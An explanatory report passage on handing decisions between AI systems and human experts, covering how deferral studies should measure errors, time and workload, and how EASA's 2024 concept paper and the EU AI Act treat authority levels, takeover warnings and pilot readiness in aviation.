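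A more serious limit is that the method assumes each case's result is independent of what happens to the other cases. Fatigue, queues and practice all break this assumption. If deferring 50 more scans tires a radiologist, she will do worse on all the scans she reads, including those far from the threshold. The comparison at the threshold also uses her current accuracy. If the system has made her less accurate, the estimate will not include that loss, and the hospital would need her results from before the system arrived to measure it. Palomba and colleagues leave the effect of deferral on human behaviour to future work.

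Decisions that affect the outcome are even harder to evaluate. A mammogram has the same right answer whoever reads it, but a lender that charged a customer 8% interest never learns what would have happened at 6%. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, work with records like the lender's, which contain results only for the actions people took. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, also account for the possibility that people may have acted on information missing from the records. But they assume that an expert who receives a deferred case will do what the expert did in the past, an assumption CoDoC's tests also rely on.

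### What a handover study should report

A study of deferral should report at least the team's errors on all cases, the model's errors on the cases it kept, and the errors of both the model and the human on the cases it deferred. It should count missed cases and false alarms separately, because a combined accuracy figure would hide CoDoC's trade-off between them. It should also report what the human was told, since one message changed accuracy by more than three points in the wildlife experiment.

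These counts leave out time, so a study should also report how long people took from the alert to their decision or, in a vehicle, to stable control. An average doesn't show how slow the slowest responses were, so where there is a time limit, the most useful figure is the share of people who exceeded it. Response times also help to interpret accuracy. If people in the wildlife experiment had spent longer on the images they knew to be deferred, that would have supported the idea that they were concentrating harder.

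To measure how many errors a handover causes, researchers need a comparison group. Suppose 100 people who have been driving all along reach some roadworks, and 5 of them make a serious mistake. Another 100 take over from an automated car six seconds before the same roadworks, and 12 of them make one. The handover accounts for about 7 of those 12 mistakes. A designer who estimated drivers' accuracy from the first group would expect 95% and get 88%. Researchers also have to keep observing for long enough to see the errors. Flight 447 began to stall about a minute after its pilot took manual control, but in breast screening it takes two years to learn which cancers the readers missed.

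Workload is easy to mismeasure. The Swedish trial measured it by the number of readings rather than the hours spent on them. If radiologists took 20% longer over each examination in the AI group, perhaps because no colleague would check most of them, the saving in time would be 33% instead of 44%. Bondi and colleagues estimate that their system would cut a month's work on wildlife images from 302 hours to about three. That estimate allows ten seconds for every image, although they say an easy one takes about one second. At that speed, people could check all 109,000 images in about 30 hours, so the system's saving would still be large, but about a tenth of what they estimate.

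Workload should also include the number and timing of interruptions and the hours people spend on standby. Ten deferred cases in one batch disturb other work less than ten spread over a day. A driver who must stay ready to take over cannot sleep, even during an hour with nothing to do.

Finally, researchers should repeat the measurements after months of use and include some cases that people handle without the model. Skill can fade slowly when people rarely practise, and a week-long study would miss the decline.

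## EASA's guidance on human–AI teaming and shared authority

A regulator has to decide what to ask of a system's designer before anyone uses the system, while researchers can count the errors a handover causes after people have used it. EASA's 2024 concept paper, which also covers the runway-finding camera system, has a chapter on machine learning that shares work with a pilot, an air traffic controller or a maintenance engineer.

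### Who decides and who can override

EASA sorts these systems into levels by how much authority the user keeps. Authority here means being able to make decisions without the other party's approval.

| Level | What the system does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Makes every decision |
| 1B | Helps to choose between options | Makes every decision |
| 2A, cooperation | Acts automatically under the user's direction | Check every decision and step in on every action |
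| 2B, collaboration | Makes some decisions itself and acts on them | Step in on every action |
| 3A, advanced automation | Decides and acts on its own | Override it when safety requires, after an alert |
| 3B | Decides and acts on its own | Nothing, because no user is involved |

At Level 2A, the system helps the user reach the user's own goal, for example by setting up the aircraft for landing, and the designer fixes the division of tasks in advance. At Level 2B, the user and the system share a goal and an awareness of the situation. They can redistribute tasks during the flight, but each task belongs to only one of them at a time. EASA's example is a virtual copilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew. In a descent, it might manage the speed while the pilot manages attitude and trim.

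At Level 3A, the user no longer watches continuously. For example, an operator might supervise a fleet of drones and end one drone's flight after an alert. This level is the closest to learning to defer, because the system determines when to involve the person. But the 2024 paper sets objectives only for Levels 1 and 2. Its handover guidance therefore covers only users who are already supervising continuously, and omits Level 3A users, who are the most likely to be unprepared.

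A system's level reflects the most it can do and stays the same throughout a flight. The autopilot on flight 447 would have no level, because engineers wrote its rules by hand and the scheme covers only systems with machine learning. At first, EASA will not accept machine learning components in aircraft if they need either of the two highest levels of development assurance. For now, that probably rules out an assistant with full control of an airliner's flight path.

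### An assistant that has to hand over

In a hypothetical case, a Level 2B assistant controls an airliner's speed and flight path in the cruise while the only pilot on the flight deck arranges a diversion by radio for a sick passenger. Ice starts to build up faster than in any of the assistant's training data, and its monitors predict that the assistant will leave its operational design domain in three minutes.

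Under EASA's objective HF-01, the assistant should build its own picture of the situation. EASA defines this picture as covering the environment, the system and the user's state, and allowing some projection into the near future. Here it would include the ice, the assistant's falling confidence and a pilot who is talking and hasn't looked at her flight display for a minute. Most deferral rules in the research literature don't use the pilot's state as an input. However, EASA's suggestions for meeting the objective are almost entirely about the aircraft and its surroundings, and don't specify what the system should measure about the pilot.

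Under HF-03, the pilot and the assistant should also share a picture of the situation. The designer has to ensure that the assistant's picture reflects the pilot's, and that the assistant can change it at her request. Such a change could do harm if she is mistaken. If she takes a real drop in airspeed for an instrument fault and tells the assistant to disregard it, the two pictures would match but both would be wrong. EASA asks designers to check in trials that the system's picture matches the user's, but trials during development can't establish what a pilot understands during a particular flight.

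The warning falls under EXP-19, which calls for information about unsafe operating conditions to reach the user in time for her to act. Under EXP-18, her training should include procedures for such warnings. Since she is on the radio, she could miss a spoken message. EASA recommends a display or a vibration when the user's hearing is occupied. Another objective, HF-25, covers adapting the form of communication to her workload and fatigue. The user's state has its clearest effect here, but it changes only how the assistant communicates, not whether or when it hands over.

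Under HF-06, a system in a complex, abnormal situation should identify the problem, share a diagnosis that includes the root cause with the pilot, propose a solution and explain the consequences. The assistant might report that the ice is beyond its limits, propose that the pilot take over the flight path and descend into warmer air, and add that it will no longer manage the speed. A system that met HF-06 would have told the crew of flight 447 that the probes were blocked.

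An assistant at the edge of its training data may also diagnose faults poorly. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, warns that an AI system at the limits of its design domain may stop answering, or invent a solution without telling the user. HF-06 should therefore work best for faults the designers foresaw.

A full diagnosis also takes time to absorb. Under EXP-15, the designer sets the timing of explanations according to the urgency, the user's needs and the effect on the operation. EASA suggests explaining an action beforehand if it affects the flight, partly to avoid startling the crew, but sees no benefit in a real-time explanation when time is critical. The pilot can have the whole diagnosis if there are three minutes left, but if there are only ten seconds, she needs the nose angle and thrust to set before she needs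 the cause.

HF-04 draws on the practice of having a second person check important decisions. If the procedures require a check on one of the assistant's decisions, the assistant should ask the pilot to confirm it. Whether a handover counts as such a decision would depend on those procedures. Confirmation would show that the pilot had noticed the request, but not that she had understood it. On flight 447, for example, the pilot flying announced within seconds that he had the controls.

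HF-09 allows the pilot and the assistant to redistribute tasks during the flight. EASA gives the example of a pilot who tells the system to handle communication for the rest of the flight. The assistant could propose this before handing over the flight path, so that the pilot is done with the radio when she takes over. This would make her readier, which a rule that only chooses between model and human can't do. But HF-09 includes no protection against repeated handovers. If the ice comes and goes around the assistant's limit, the flight path could change hands several times in a few minutes. A compulsory wait between handovers, like the one EASA set in 2010 for re-engaging the autopilot, would help.

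The assistant still has a role after the handover. Under HF-07, it should detect poor decisions by the user when time is critical, alert her and help. If she raises the nose while the ice is slowing the aircraft, it should suggest a better action early enough for her to carry it out. EASA notes that anyone judging her decision has to consider what she knew at the time. Most methods for learning to defer stop at the handover, so HF-07 is a useful addition. But the assistant gave up control because it was no longer reliable in these conditions, so its advice could mislead her, as the flight director's probably did on flight 447.

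The pilot might also refuse to take over. The assistant should be able to act on her arguments, but it would still be unfit to fly in that ice. EASA's risk mitigation objectives suggest one answer, which is to monitor the machine learning component's output and switch to a traditional backup system if necessary. A conventional autopilot that held a safe nose angle and thrust might gain some time. However, EASA intends such backups to address gaps in the evidence about the machine learning, and has not proposed them for pilots who aren't ready.

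### Time, switching, readiness and practice

The 2024 objectives on human factors, explanations to users and training contain no minimum takeover time, no limit on switching, no readiness test before a handover and no set amount of practice. They do touch on all four subjects:

| Subject | Nearest objectives | What the designer or operator still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | EXP-19: warn in time for the user to act; HF-07: leave enough time to carry out the advice | The number of seconds or minutes |
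| Switching | HF-09: tasks can move during the flight; HF-27: make clear who has which task | How often they may move, and any hysteresis |
| Readiness | HF-01: include the user's state; HF-25: adapt communication to it | What to measure, and which results should prevent or delay a handover |
| Practice | ET-08: assess the risk of de-skilling and address it through training | What people practise, and how often |

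A single time limit for handovers would make little sense across aviation, because the same objectives apply to a pilot near the ground, who has little time, and to an engineer inspecting a parked aircraft, who can take an hour. The ten-second rule for cars is easier to write because every driver on a motorway faces roughly the same task.

But if the designer chooses the number, it will depend on the designer's assumptions about people. Those assumptions can be wrong, as they were about A330 crews who lost their airspeed readings.

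Objective SA-03 could help catch such a mistake. EASA asks designers to set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods to check whether their assumptions still hold once the system is in service. For example, suppose the safety case assumes that no more than 1% of pilots take longer than 30 seconds to regain stable control, and that airlines record 100 handovers a year. The designer could promise a review after any year with four or more late takeovers. This would trigger a review in about 2% of years if the true rate of late takeovers is 1%, and in about 74% of years if it is 5%. But if each late takeover could end in a crash, four are a lot to wait for, so this check can't replace tests with unprepared pilots before the system enters service.

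The data for this check should exist, because EASA wants systems to record enough to reconstruct their interactions with the user, including any breakdown in cooperation. Investigators would then know what the assistant had displayed before an accident.

Binding EU law already requires some practice. Under the regulation on aircrew, an airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs, approaches and landings in the previous 90 days, in the aircraft or a suitable simulator. These keep up handling skills but don't exercise diagnosis, the weak point of the pilots Casner and colleagues tested. Under ORG-08 of the concept paper, pilots' licences should take account of AI. EASA lists the aircrew regulation among those to be amended, so lawmakers could add a requirement to practise taking over from an AI system.

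### What the assistant may learn about its pilot

A system that adapted to its pilot could handle several of these problems better than fixed rules, but EASA's limits on learning would exclude some of the methods researchers have tested. The 2024 paper covers only models that developers freeze before approval. According to Halldale, the proposed rules also forbid continuous learning during operations in certified environments.

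The method of Dang and colleagues, which keeps learning which expert to trust, would therefore not qualify. The recurrent network of Mou and colleagues still might, because its weights stay fixed after training and only its running summary of the expert's recent answers changes. FALCON's policy for tired experts also stays fixed in use, but its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, which the 2024 paper does not cover.

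The restriction makes certification easier because the system that flies is the one the authority examined. But an assistant built with a wrong estimate of how quickly pilots respond will repeat the error on every flight until the manufacturer updates it.

### Which texts bind

The 2024 concept paper is guidance that EASA describes as neither definitive nor detailed, but parts of it can still become binding on a manufacturer. EASA has already applied its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular design.

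| Text | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Guidance; binding only where EASA writes it into a project |
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024 | Binding law, but its oversight rules reach aircraft through aviation rules |
| First proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | Draft; comments closed in March 2026 |
| Concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Draft guidance; comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
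| Second proposed rules | Planned for 2026 | Not yet published in September 2026 |

The first proposal, a Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA), contains general specifications for trustworthy AI at Levels 1 and 2. EASA wrote it in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The second proposal will connect those specifications to the rules for each area of aviation, and was due in 2026 according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments on the first proposal.

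Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, is one of the requirements for high-risk systems, but it doesn't apply directly to an aircraft manufacturer. Article 108 instead amends the EU's basic aviation law so that the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI safety components.

Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They should be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the risk of over-relying on it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. These requirements describe a person who is watching and chooses when to step in. In a handover, the system determines when the person must take over, and Article 14 doesn't specify how long they should have to get ready. Lawyers also find some flexibility in the human-oversight provisions. In Principle's *Human oversight of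 AI systems* notes that systems should have built-in constraints that the systems themselves can't override, but only "where appropriate".

Proposed Issue 03 extends the guidance to Level 3, where the user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post on the proposal's opening chapters, describes two new forms of oversight. In remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, a separate system monitors in place of a person. EASA intends both to satisfy Article 14.

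Under remote oversight, the person may not be ready to step in, since they may have been doing something else for hours. Delegated oversight avoids this problem because a machine can monitor continuously. But Article 14 calls for oversight by natural persons. EASA would presumably have to argue that the people who design and check the oversight system exercise that oversight in advance, or that taking Article 14 into account allows a substitute for human oversight.

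The same draft would let a system qualify for a one-level reduction in its assurance requirements if it makes operations safer overall. Assessments of that benefit should measure how well the human and the system perform together, including errors caused by handovers. The draft also allows developers to gather experience in "shadow operations". If a shadow system has no control to give up, developers can learn how often it would have called a pilot, but not how well the pilot would have taken over.

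EASA's published summaries of the 2025 proposal and of Issue 03 mention none of the four subjects in the earlier table, but they are short and may well omit such details. EASA (2026) does recognise the underlying problem in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. It warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking applicants whether the human's expected role is realistic in abnormal operations.

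### Calling back a sleeping pilot

This question is hardest when one pilot is asleep, as could happen in extended minimum-crew operations. One pilot would fly the cruise alone while the other rested, and both would be on the flight deck for take-off and landing. Airbus and Dassault have worked on the idea. A study commissioned by EASA and led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre concluded in 2025 that, with present cockpits, the same level of safety as with two pilots at the controls could not be sufficiently demonstrated. The hazards included the lone pilot falling ill or asleep, the loss of cross-checking, and sleep inertia (grogginess after waking).

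EASA's guidance already comes close to setting a minimum takeover time for sleep inertia. On long flights, one of two pilots may take a short nap in the seat, known as controlled rest. The guidance limits the rest to 45 minutes and recommends a further 20 minutes before that pilot takes control, followed by a briefing. Those 20 minutes are longer than the whole emergency on flight 447, which lasted less than five minutes.

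In the deferral rule with a time limit, a sleeping pilot has almost no chance of being ready within a few minutes, however skilled she is. She can help with a slow problem, such as a fuel leak or a change of destination, but the pilot at the controls has to handle faster problems alone or with the automation. A good policy would therefore wake the resting pilot before she was needed, for instance half an hour before the aircraft reached a storm belt. The sequential rule of Joshi and colleagues likewise defers early when waiting would make the outcome worse.

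If the lone pilot collapsed, the automation would have to fly the aircraft unsupervised until the other pilot was fit to take over. Since EASA classifies a system by its full capability, an AI assistant designed for that emergency would presumably belong at Level 3A, even if it spent almost every flight working at Level 2B. It would then fall outside the 2024 objectives.

### Pilots and industry

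The European Cockpit Association, which also opposes reduced crews, argues in Halldale's article that only humans should have authority to make decisions, and warns against rules that could grant AI even limited authority where safety is critical. Taken literally, this would rule out Level 2B as well as Level 3, because a Level 2B system makes some decisions itself. An assistant that only gave information or advice, or acted under full direction, could still be acceptable. Limiting AI to these roles would remove many handover problems because the pilot would always make the decision, though she could still come to rely on the advice.

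Some companies are aiming at that more modest role. A system from Kairós Aeroespacial, one of ten finalists in a competition at EASA's 2026 AI conference, helps crews organise information and compare options. Ryan reports that the company says "the pilot remains the decision-maker". From that description, the system would belong at Level 1B.

Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in the same Halldale article that EASA doesn't expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035, or a Level 3B system before 2050. He advises flight schools to concentrate on Level 1 for now. If he is right, regulators have several years to collect evidence on how quickly and how well pilots take over, and could set limits before approving the first system that needs them.

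Much of that evidence would have to come from pilots at work. The association wants pilots' operational data to be used only with their collective consent, and with protection against punitive or commercial use. A readiness monitor would record when a pilot was tired, distracted or slow, so pilots who feared for their jobs would have a reason to oppose it, even if it made handovers safer.
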